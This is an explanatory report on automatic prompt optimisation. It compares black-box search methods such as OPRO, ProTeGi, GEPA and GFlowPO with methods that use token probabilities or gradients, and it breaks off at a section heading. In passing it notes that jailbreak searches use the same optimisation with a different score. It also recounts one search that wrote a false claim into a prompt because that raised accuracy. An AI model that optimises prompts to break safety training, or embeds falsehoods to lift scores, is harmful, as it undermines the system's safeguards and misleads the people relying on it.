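# Optimising natural-language prompts with a model's token probabilities and gradients, compared with black-box search

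## What is being optimised, and what kinds of access are there?

Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for a text that, placed in front of a task, makes a language model do the task better without changing the model itself. People have long searched by hand, trying a wording, reading the results and trying another. The search is useful because slight variations in a prompt can change the quality of the output a good deal, which Das, Kamoi and colleagues (2025), in *GREATER*, call prompt sensitivity.

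A program can run the same loop much faster than a person can. How much it learns from each attempt depends on what information it can access. A black-box search uses only the text the model writes and any score computed from that text. A white-box search also uses numbers from inside the model: the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or gradients, which show how its error would change if the prompt changed.

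### How a language model reads and writes

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a short word, a piece of a long one or a punctuation mark. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token, and roughly 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

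Training sets the probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how much training affects output by giving two models the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, trained only to continue text, gives George W. Bush's name and then runs on into state governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was further trained to answer people, gives his name and dates in office, then stops. Prompt optimisation leaves the weights fixed and tries to change the model's behaviour through the input alone.

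In a deployed assistant, much of that input is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application's builder writes and the model receives along with each user's messages. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, defines these as instructions the model should follow regardless of what the user sends (for its newer models, OpenAI calls them developer messages). Google gives the example "Answer as concisely as possible". System prompts are an obvious thing to optimise because the same text may be used in a very large number of conversations.

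### The problem stated formally

Suppose there is a small set of *n* examples, each a pair (*x*, *y*) of an input and a wanted output. Write *f*(*x*; *p*) for what the target model, the model whose behaviour the prompt is meant to change, produces from input *x* under prompt *p*. Let *m* be a function that scores this output against *y*. The task is then to find

*p*\* = argmax over *p* of (1/*n*) Σ *m*(*f*(*x*; *p*), *y*),

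the prompt with the highest average score over the examples. Das and colleagues write it with a sum in place of the average, which picks the same winner. If each *x* is a yes/no question and *m* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is plain accuracy. But *m* can be anything computable, such as a grade from another model. It can also reward bad behaviour. Researchers who look for prompts that break a model's safety training are solving the same problem with a different *m*.

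Searching for the best prompt is hard because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens, and scoring each one takes *n* runs of the model. A prompt also can't change gradually from one wording to another, because a token is either in the prompt or not. Every practical method therefore needs a way to propose promising candidates. Often a second language model, the optimiser model, writes or edits them, and sometimes the target model does this itself.

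### Likelihood, loss and a worked example

The model's token probabilities give more information than accuracy, which uses only the final answer. The usual way to summarise them is the log-likelihood of the wanted output. This is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token of that output, given everything before it. The sum equals the logarithm of the whole output's probability, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities. A token the model is certain of contributes 0, and less probable tokens contribute increasingly negative numbers. A search that minimises uses a loss, which is usually the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, also known as cross-entropy.

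As an example, the table gives the probability of the right answer to each of four yes/no questions under two prompts, A and B.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Question 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Question 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Question 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Right answers | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Mean log-likelihood | −0.40 | −0.63 |

If the model always gives the more probable of the two answers, it gets the first three questions right and the fourth wrong under either prompt. The prompts therefore have the same accuracy, but A has the higher mean log-likelihood. For A the natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.223, −0.357 and −0.916, with a mean of −0.40. For B they are −0.598, −0.511, −0.598 and −0.799, with a mean of −0.63. These means correspond to probabilities of about 0.67 for A and 0.53 for B, which is close to the 0.5 of a random guess.

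A black-box search could also find this out, but only by asking the questions many times. If the model samples its answers according to their probabilities, A will average 2.8 right answers out of four and B only 2.15. Even after 100 repeats of one question, the estimate of a probability near one half still has a standard error of about five percentage points. Probability access, the ability to read the probability the target model gives to chosen tokens, provides that figure the first time the question is asked.

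Prompt B comes closer than prompt A to getting question 4 right, and a slightly better version of B might score four out of four. The mean log-likelihood is still higher for A, because it also rises when the model becomes more certain about questions it already answers correctly. This is one reason a higher likelihood does not always mean a better prompt.

### What a gradient adds

The loss measures how well a prompt did, but doesn't identify which word to change. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each number that goes into the calculation, meaning how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation computes these slopes by running the model forwards to get the loss, then working backwards through the same steps. Ordinary training uses the slopes for the model's weights, whereas gradient-based prompt search keeps the weights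 fixed and uses the slopes for the numbers that represent the prompt.

This works because, as Das and colleagues point out, only the prompt affects the loss once the input is fixed. When a model reasons before answering, they let it write out its reasoning, append a short phrase to elicit the final answer, and compute the loss on what follows. They argue that computing the loss straight after the question would give the search the wrong objective.

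For a hard prompt, the gradient only estimates the effect of replacing a token, because it describes very small changes and swapping one token for another is a much larger change. A careful search therefore checks the estimate by running the model on the new wording.

### Hard prompts and soft prompts

A hard prompt consists of real tokens. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token in all later calculations. A soft prompt consists of vectors from the start. Prompt tuning, the basic version of this idea, adds a short sequence of such vectors to the input and adjusts them using gradients while the model's weights stay fixed, as Nakajima, Kim and colleagues describe in *A Survey for LLM Tuning Methods*. Prefix tuning, a related method, also adds learned vectors at every layer of the model.

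Soft prompts avoid the difficulty with jumps, because a vector can change by an arbitrarily small amount. But the learned vectors need not match the embedding of any token, so people cannot read them as text or type them into a chat window. They also depend on the embeddings of the model they were trained with, so they are awkward even to try on a different model.

A hard prompt can be typed into any text box, but it may not be readable, since it can be a string of unrelated word fragments and punctuation marks. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which indicates how unexpected a text is to a language model. It equals *e* raised to the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. Fluent text usually has low perplexity, so some searches add perplexity to the loss as a penalty to keep the prompt close to ordinary language.

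### Three levels of access

Nakajima and colleagues sort 36 methods of adapting language models by the access each requires. Black-box methods need only input and output text. Grey-box methods need some internal quantities, such as output log-probabilities or input embeddings, and white-box methods need the weights. Some people use "white-box" more broadly, to include any prompt search that uses probabilities, gradients or both. Obtaining probabilities is very different from obtaining gradients, so it matters which a given result relied on.

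With access to text alone, each query in the example above returns one word. Prompt A gives a wrong answer on question 4, and nothing shows whether the model was close to the right one. On tasks with longer outputs, the text provides much more information. An optimiser model can read a failed attempt, write a critique and use it to revise the prompt. This feedback is often called a "textual gradient", although no derivatives are computed. It can contain information that no single probability holds, such as that the model misread a unit of measurement.

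With probability access, the searcher sees the model's answer and the probability it assigned to the wanted answer, such as 0.4. The searcher can then rank prompts that tie on accuracy and detect small improvements before they change any answer, but still has to guess which words to alter.

With gradient access, one forward and one backward pass give the loss and a rough estimate of how it would change after replacing any one token in the prompt with any other in the vocabulary. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about two million estimates. Gradient access requires the model's weights and hardware that can run the backward pass. Having the weights also gives complete probability access, because one can feed in any desired output and read off the probability of each of its tokens, however unlikely the output is.

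### Who has which access in late 2026

Commercial interfaces do not return gradients with respect to the prompt, and few of the leading commercial models still return token probabilities. OpenAI documents its terms most fully. According to its reference page, a programmer can request the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. A token outside the top 20 gets the placeholder value −9999.0.

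The top 20 token probabilities are enough for yes/no questions, since both answers will normally be among them. For longer outputs, they are not enough to calculate the log-likelihood of the wanted answer. The interface only returns probabilities at each step of the text the model wrote, so if the model departs from the wanted answer at the first word, all later probabilities are conditioned on the wrong text. If the wanted token is outside the top 20, the interface returns a placeholder instead of its probability. A search starting from a bad prompt then can't detect whether a new prompt has made that token more probable, which it needs to do to improve the prompt.

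Reasoning models are the larger gap in access. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they give no access to probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they give access only with reasoning switched off. A prompt chosen using those probabilities has been shown to work on a model that answers immediately, but most users of these models want them to think first.

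The API's behaviour has not always matched the documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned alternatives for each token, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when the user requested two or more. Another user reported that GPT-5.4 later worked with 20 alternatives, but its smaller version still failed.

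Google has offered log-probabilities for some Gemini models but not for its newer ones. In a survey drawn up in 2024, Nakajima and colleagues listed Gemini as a black-box model and OpenAI's models as grey-box. Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. By April 2026, users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, were getting an error message that the newer models did not support them. When J_Kvt asked on the same forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

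J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but since 18 September 2026 Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who were already using them. Google Cloud's reference page still describes the feature, with 1 to 20 candidates per position, but does not list which models support it, so it is unclear whether Gemini 4 does.

Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. The Chinese edition of the layer's documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field in the response as always empty. According to the English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer silently ignores most unsupported fields, so a search program that requests probabilities may well receive only text and no error.

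Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, have no such limits. Anyone with the hardware can read every probability and compute every gradient. Das and colleagues ran their gradient search on models of this kind, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. An open-weight model rented through someone else's interface is still subject to that interface's limits. Companies that keep their weights private have the same full access to their own models.

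An outsider who wants a better prompt for GPT-6 Astra can therefore either search with text alone or run a white-box search on an open-weight model and rely on transfer. Transfer means using the resulting prompt, unchanged, on a model it was not optimised for.

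## How does black-box prompt search work?

Almost every black-box method repeats the same four steps. An optimiser model proposes new prompts, the target model tries a set of examples with each prompt, a program scores the outputs, and the search keeps the best prompts to build on in the next round. The search stops when the scores stop rising or the budget runs out. Researchers count the budget in runs of the target model, also called rollouts, because these are usually the main cost. A run is one attempt at one example, however many model calls it takes.

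The methods differ mostly in what the optimiser model is given before it writes a prompt. In 2022 this was a handful of examples, and by late 2026 it could be the complete logs of many runs.

### The methods of 2022 and 2023

APE (2022) gives the optimiser model some inputs with their correct outputs and asks for the instruction that would connect them. It samples many candidate instructions, scores them, and asks for paraphrases of the best. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) calls this search "directionless" because the request for a paraphrase includes nothing about what the prompt got wrong. *GFlowPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a request similar to APE's first one. It tells the model that a friend received an instruction and five inputs, lists what the friend wrote for each input, and leaves the instruction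 for the model to fill in.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced OPRO in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. They gave the optimiser model a list of earlier prompts with their accuracies, sorted from worst to best, along with a few examples of the task, and asked it for a prompt that would score higher. Each step produced up to eight new prompts, which they scored and added to the list.

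The idea depends on a model's ability to continue a trend. Yang and colleagues first tested this on ordinary numerical problems. In one, the optimiser model had to find two numbers that minimised an error it could see only as a score. When its earlier attempts showed the error falling as the pair changed from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next.

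On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the target model PaLM 2-L scored 34.0% with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." The best instruction from OPRO, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," reached 80.2%, and another, "Break this down," reached 79.9%. With GPT-4 as the optimiser, the best instruction was a longer sentence about combining "numerical command and clear thinking", which scored 74.5%. These instructions contain no information about mathematics and mostly get the model to write out its working, which most current models do without being asked.

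ProTeGi, the method of Pryzant and colleagues, uses textual feedback on why a prompt failed, which scores alone don't show. It runs the current prompt on 64 examples, collects the errors in groups of four, and asks a model for four reasons why the prompt could have caused each group of errors. It then asks the model to rewrite the prompt to fix each problem, and finally asks for two paraphrases of each rewrite.

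This quickly creates more candidates than the search can afford to test. ProTeGi carries four prompts from round to round, a technique known as beam search, and considers eight randomly chosen successors of each. To choose among them it borrows a method for gambling on slot machines with unknown payouts. At step *t* it tests the candidate with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(log *t* / *N*),

where *Q* is the candidate's estimated score so far, *N* is the number of examples already spent on it, and *c* sets how much the search favours candidates it knows little about. Promising prompts therefore get more tests and poor ones soon stop getting any. On a task of spotting attempts to break a chatbot's rules, this rule led to an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.85. Spreading the same number of tests evenly led to 0.77.

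Across four classification tasks with GPT-3.5, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% and on an APE-style search by 3.9%. Performance peaked after about three rounds. The critiques were sometimes wrong. In one case, the target model failed to flag a user's request for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project" as an attack. The critique attributed the error to the prompt's overly narrow focus on attacks, and the rewrite changed the task to detecting messages about child grooming. Such a rewrite does little harm if the scoring step rejects it.

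EvoPrompt, also from 2023, uses an evolutionary algorithm to propose prompts. It maintains a population of prompts, and the optimiser model creates new ones by either combining two of them (crossover) or altering one (mutation). It keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

### GEPA, step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined textual feedback with evolution, and later papers commonly use their method as the one to beat. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto. It works on systems that call a language model several times with a different prompt for each job, such as writing a search query, summarising what comes back and answering the question. The procedure is:

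1. Divide the examples into a feedback set, which the optimiser model may read, and a validation set, which supplies only scores. Score the starting prompts on every validation example.
2. Pick a parent from the pool of candidates, using the rule described below.
3. Pick one of the parent's prompts to revise, taking each in turn.
4. Run the parent on three feedback examples. Record everything the system wrote, the scores, and any text the scorer produced, such as an error message from a compiler.
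5. Give all of this to the optimiser model and ask it to rewrite the prompt. The request tells it to include specialised facts about the task, since the target model may not have them later.
6. Run the new version on the same three examples. If its average score is higher than the parent's, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best validation average.

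The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to the second step. GEPA finds the best score that any candidate has achieved on each validation example, and keeps the candidates that hold at least one of these records. It then drops any candidate that another one matches or beats on every example, and picks a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of records each holds. Suppose candidate A solves questions 1 and 2, B solves only question 3, and C solves only question 1. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question. It then picks A with probability two-thirds and B with probability one-third. A search that always picked the candidate with the highest average score would never revise B, even though only B solves question 3.

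This rule mattered in tests on Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. Averaged over four tasks, GEPA improved on the starting prompts by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best candidate and 5.1 points for a beam search like ProTeGi's.

GEPA's prompts are much longer than OPRO's. One starting prompt, for a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned it into a page of instructions for writing the second search query. They explain that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second should look for whatever is missing. If the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, they suggest a query such as "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". That example seems to come from a particular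 training question, but the advice around it is general.

### GEPA compared with training the weights

Agrawal and colleagues claim in the title of their GEPA paper that prompt search can outperform reinforcement learning, which changes the target model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates a group of answers for each training example, here 12, and adjusts the weights to favour those that scored above the group's average. They trained with four examples per step for 500 steps, or 24,000 runs in total. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B.

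| Task | Starting prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (hiding private details from another model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
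| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, but most of its lead came from the two that involve searching for documents. On AIME, where the model needs to get better at mathematics, GRPO scored six points higher.

The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA had found its final prompt after 678 runs. The figure includes all 24,000 of GRPO's runs but only GEPA's runs up to its best prompt. If GEPA's whole budget is counted, GRPO uses about 3 to 13 times as many runs. GEPA uses most of its runs for validation. On HotpotQA, with 300 validation examples, the budget allows at most 22 full passes through the validation set.

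The two methods also learned from different information. GRPO received one number per run, while on HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's optimiser model also received a list of the documents the system had failed to find. This is an advantage of working in text, since a written list is easy to put in a prompt and hard to use in a weight update. However, the result depends on having a scorer that returns an explanation with its score. The GRPO runs were also fairly light, training a small set of added weights after some manual tuning. When Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer, the gap was similar.

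GEPA can also optimise prompts for models whose weights are private. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average score across six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. TextGrad, which also relies on textual feedback, was the next-best prompt optimiser at 59.1. The whole GEPA experiment on that model cost $86.

The check on three examples in step 6 is a weak filter. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, examined 458 rewrites that had passed it, taken from searches with GEPA and several variants. On the full validation set, only 233 of these beat their parent, while 54 tied and 171 did worse. Improvement on the three examples had almost no correlation (0.08) with improvement on the full set. A rewrite that fixes three visible errors often breaks something else, which the search can detect only by running the full validation.

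Chen and colleagues tried to improve the odds by swapping one of the three examples for one that targets a known weakness of the parent. On a task that involves tracking a customer's requests, this beat ordinary GEPA by 2.5 points at the end of the search. In a repeat with ten pairs of searches, it led by 1.6 points at half the budget but had no lead by the end. Better-chosen feedback seems to speed up the search more reliably than it improves the final prompt.

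### Does textual feedback behave like a gradient?

ProTeGi and TextGrad call their critiques gradients. In this analogy, the prompt is a weight and the written criticism is the direction in which to change it. Some software packages extend the analogy to the chain rule, which backpropagation uses to pass a slope back through each stage of a calculation. A model criticises the answer, uses that criticism to work out what is wrong with the prompt, and then rewrites the prompt.

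In December 2025, Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested whether this is a good description in their paper *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with invented operators. Each search had 30 training questions and took ten steps of three questions each. In the main tests, they adopted every rewrite without checking it, as ordinary gradient descent does, and they repeated each test 30 times.

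If the chain rule mattered, replacing the three stages with a single request to improve the prompt should have made the results worse. It did on the lying puzzles, but there was no clear difference on the science questions. The single request did slightly better on arithmetic, though the difference was not statistically significant.

In a more telling test, Melcer and colleagues gave the optimiser model wrong answers. Real gradients computed from wrong labels would train a model to give wrong answers, so accuracy should have collapsed if the optimiser's feedback worked like a gradient. They found no significant drop on any of the three tasks. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy, but only on the lying puzzles.

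They also continued the search for 100 steps, and the training score levelled off after the first pass through the data. By contrast, a model trained for a long time on 30 examples starts to memorise them, so its score on those examples keeps rising after its score on new ones has stopped. When the labels were consistently wrong, the search did not find prompts that reproduced them.

Melcer and colleagues think the rewrites mostly teach general habits, such as working step by step, keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit, or not giving up. As an example, they traced how the search produced one very successful prompt for the lying puzzles. A second model judged the answers without seeing the solutions. It wrongly judged that one puzzle had a definite answer, and the feedback then extended this claim to all of them. The resulting prompt included the instruction "NEVER accept 'unknown'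 prematurely" and the false statement that every puzzle has a solution. Accuracy still rose, because the target model had been answering "unknown" too often and that was seldom the right answer.

With 30 repeats, the tests had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect and could easily have missed a moderate one. The versions that checked each rewrite on validation questions had only five repeats and a 12% chance of detecting a large effect, so finding no difference there is very weak evidence that none exists. All the results come from one model. OPRO's prompts kept improving over many steps in 2023, but Melcer and colleagues suggest that newer models may write most of a good prompt on the first attempt.

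A follow-up on the lying puzzles helps explain why these methods work even if the analogy fails. Generating one rewrite per step and rejecting it if it scored worse was not significantly better than accepting every rewrite. Performance did improve significantly when five rewrites were generated and the best was kept, and much of that benefit came from having more attempts to choose from, which is closer to APE's sampling than to following a gradient.

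### Training a model to write prompts

All the methods so far keep the optimiser model's weights fixed and store what the search has learned only as text. Another group of methods uses reinforcement learning to train the optimiser model itself. The target model stays fixed and the search needs only its scores, so these methods still treat the target as a black box. StablePrompt (2024) trains the optimiser with the PPO algorithm, and PRL (2025) uses GRPO. Both learn only from prompts that the current version of the optimiser just wrote, which wastes most of the compute-intensive scoring.

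GFlowPO, from Cho and colleagues, reuses old prompts. It gives each prompt *p* a reward

*R*(*p*) = *A*(*p*) · *q*(*p*).

Here *A*(*p*) is the number of training examples the target model answers correctly under the prompt, plus a small constant, and *q*(*p*) is the probability that the original, untrained optimiser model would write that prompt. The second factor favours natural wording, much like the perplexity penalty described earlier. Cho and colleagues count correct answers rather than use their likelihood because the likelihood predicted test accuracy poorly, a problem discussed in the next section.

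Training then makes the following quantity small, where *π*(*p*) is the probability that the current optimiser writes the prompt and *Z* is a constant that the method estimates from each batch:

(log *Z* + log *π*(*p*) − log *R*(*p*))².

This equals zero when *π*(*p*) = *R*(*p*)/*Z*, so a prompt with twice the reward should appear twice as often. This target keeps some variety, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one kind of high-scoring prompt. The formula holds for any prompt, whichever version of the optimiser wrote it, so the search can store old prompts with their scores and train on them again without rerunning the target model.

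The second part of GFlowPO needs no training. Each request to the optimiser model includes two earlier prompts picked at random and one from among the best so far. This is similar to OPRO, and it improves scores more than the first part does. On ten text-generation tasks, the version with neither part scored 74.4. Reusing old prompts in training raised this to 75.2, showing the optimiser earlier prompts raised it to 78.0, and doing both raised it to 80.2.

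GFlowPO averaged 78.7% on six text-classification tasks, ahead of PRL (76.0%), StablePrompt (75.8%) and GEPA (75.2%). On 24 tasks that require inferring a rule from examples, it scored 65.0, compared with 57.7 for StablePrompt and 49.8 for GEPA. Its lead was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, where it scored 82.8 and GEPA scored 80.1. On MMLU's exam questions, it scored 55.6, slightly below GEPA's 56.3.

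These experiments suit a trained prompt writer because the target models had at most 11 billion parameters and many of the tasks needed only a short instruction. Cho and colleagues point out that most methods based on written feedback rely on powerful commercial models and often perform worse with small ones. Their classification and multiple-choice tests also weren't strictly black-box, since they took the label with the highest token probability as the target's answer.

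### Coding agents that read the logs

GEPA gives its optimiser model three examples at a time. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (September 2026), Singh, Gautam and colleagues instead provided all the examples at once and dropped the loop. They ran the target model with its starting prompt on 35 to 50 tasks and saved the logs. They then gave the logs to a coding agent, a model that can write and run programs, and asked it to write rules that would make a future agent more accurate and efficient. They used the resulting file as the new prompt, without further runs or validation.

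The agent was Claude Sonnet 5 working in Claude Code, and the target was GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off. In 24 such sessions, the agent typically alternated between writing code to compute failure rates by task type and reading the individual runs that looked worst. By counting, it could find patterns that nobody would notice in three examples. In one set of logs, the target had called a lookup tool 284 times, and 123 of those calls were exact repeats.

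The coding agent could also notice actions that the target model had failed to take. In a simulated telephone-support task, some customers had no service partly because of an unpaid bill, but the target model had never used the payment tool. The coding agent wrote a rule about this, while GEPA and a rival search called SkillOpt, working from the same logs, did not.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Coding agent | GEPA | SkillOpt |
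|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) | 56.7 | 83.3 | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| Retail customer service | 32.5 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 38.3 |
| Telephone support | 19.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 25.8 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 39.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 | 38.7 |

The coding agent's average gain was 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA and 5.3 for SkillOpt, though SkillOpt's ALFWorld runs used a different set-up with a baseline of 58.7. Writing each prompt with the agent cost about $1.60, or $6.40 for all four benchmarks, against $8.40 for GEPA and $142.50 for SkillOpt.

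This comparison has limits that weaken it as evidence against search. GEPA had a budget of 120 runs, compared with the thousands that Agrawal and colleagues gave it. Doubling the budget on telephone support produced the same prompt, but Singh and colleagues don't report this check for the other tasks. When they gave the rival methods separate validation data, GEPA moved ahead on retail (46.7) and stayed ahead on spreadsheets (56.7), while SkillOpt took the lead on telephone support (44.2). The coding agent remained first only on ALFWorld, where they did not rerun the rival methods. Each test set had 40 or 50 tasks, so a single evaluation has a standard error of about seven points. An agent that works only from logs also can't learn whether its advice helps, and it can't discover a useful action that the target never tried unless the action's absence from the logs is a clue.

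Still, one careful reading of the evidence did about as well as a small search. This fits Melcer and colleagues' suggestion that newer models need few rounds.

### Do the gains shrink as target models grow?

A better target model may gain less from an optimised prompt. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) tested EvoPrompt, ProTeGi and BPO (a small model that rewrites prompts) on two large target models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks were rating the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, summarising chats and simplifying sentences.

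The gains were tiny. In relative terms, accuracy on the two classification tasks rose by an average of 0.86% for DeepSeek V3 and 1.16% for Gemini, and scores on the two writing tasks rose by 1.04% and 2.03%, respectively. For example, EvoPrompt raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on film reviews from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more correct answers on 500 test examples.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether model size was the reason by running EvoPrompt on Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. On film reviews, the relative gain fell from 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 5.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model, and it was 1.1% for DeepSeek V3. The optimised prompts differed little from the originals. For news sorting, the main addition was a statement that the text was a news article, which large models can infer but small ones may need in the prompt.

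The trend within the Qwen family is more convincing than the DeepSeek V3 result, because DeepSeek V3 differs from the Qwen models in much more than size. Zhou and colleagues tested no reasoning models and no models between 72 and 671 billion parameters, and they used only English text. They ran EvoPrompt and ProTeGi for just four rounds. A single sentence can also describe the tasks almost completely, so a better prompt could add little.

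On harder tasks, prompt search has still helped models newer than most of those Zhou and colleagues tested. GEPA gained 12 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, and the coding agent gained 16.6 points on GPT-5.4-mini. Both prompts contained information the target model could not have had in advance, such as how a particular search system fails or when a support agent has to take a payment. A larger model would lack it too, so gains of this kind may shrink more slowly. But both targets are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, and neither experiment repeated the search on the full-sized model.

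## Can token probabilities alone tell a good prompt from a bad one?

A black-box search uses most of its compute to have the target model write answers, which it then scores. With access to token probabilities, the search can instead supply the right answer and measure the probability the model assigns to it, which takes less compute. An optimiser model can still propose the candidate prompts, so the search needs no gradients. This method assumes that prompts which make right answers more probable also make the model answer correctly more often, but experiments so far suggest that this holds only loosely.

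### Earlier ways of using probabilities

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know? (2019)* describes a search for prompts that retrieve facts from a model, including one method that maximises the probability of the correct missing word. Following gradients directly was unstable and often produced unnatural English. Refining existing prompts more cautiously raised the best score possible with an ideal choice among them, but slightly lowered their combined accuracy. Some of the refined prompts had probably overfitted, meaning they suited the training examples better than new ones.

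*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), which introduced APE, gives two ways to score a candidate prompt, by its accuracy or by the log-probability of the desired answer. Log-probability was meant to distinguish more finely among poor prompts, many of which have an accuracy near zero.

Other criteria don't use the right answers. The survey *A Communication Theory Perspective on Prompting Engineering Methods for Large Language Models* (2023) includes a method that picks the prompt with the highest probability according to a language model, that is, the lowest perplexity. Such a prompt is close to the wording of the model's training data, but this is weak evidence that it describes the task correctly.

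Mutual information measures how much the model's answer depends on the question. It equals the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's average answer minus the average entropy of its answers to individual questions. For yes/no questions, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model is certain of every answer and says "yes" to half the questions. A prompt that makes the model say "yes" to everything scores 0. But a prompt that makes the model confidently wrong on every question scores the same as one that makes it always right.

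### PMPO, step by step

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMPO*, built a complete search around the probabilities of known answers. Its basic measure is the cross-entropy loss from the first section. Written out for an input *x*, a wanted output *y* and a prompt *p*, this is

*L*(*x*, *y*, *p*) = −Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁, *x*, *p*),

where *yᵢ* is the *i*-th token of *y*. The loss of a prompt, *L*(*p*), is the average over the training examples.

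Some tasks have no single right answer, only pairs in which people or a model preferred one response, *y*⁺, to another, *y*⁻. For these the method uses a pairwise preference loss,

*L*_pref = −log σ(*β*[log *P*(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*) − log *P*(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*)]).

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how sharply the loss changes with the gap (*β* was 1 in all the experiments). If the two responses are equally probable, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2 in log-probability, and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The loss depends only on the gap, so a prompt can achieve a low loss even if it makes both responses less probable.

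The search then goes as follows:

1. Start from a simple prompt, such as "Let's think step by step", and compute its loss on up to 50 training examples.
2. Have the model mark up to five parts of the prompt that could be removed without spoiling the rest, such as a rule or an example. Replace each part in turn with a mask and compute the change in loss, Δ*Lⱼ* = *L*(*p* with part *j* masked) − *L*(*p*).
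3. Select the three examples with the highest loss.
4. For each of these, show the model the task description, the current prompt, the example with its right answer, and the results of the masking. Generate four rewrites.
5. Score all 12 rewrites on the training examples. If the best has a lower loss than the current prompt, adopt it.
6. Repeat for up to 20 rounds.

A positive Δ*Lⱼ* means the part was helping, since the loss rose without it. A negative value means the part was doing harm, and a value near zero means it made little difference. This gives the optimiser model some idea of where to edit, which an accuracy score cannot do. However, if two sentences in a prompt give the same instruction, masking either one alone barely changes the loss, so both may look useless.

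### Why a known answer takes only one pass

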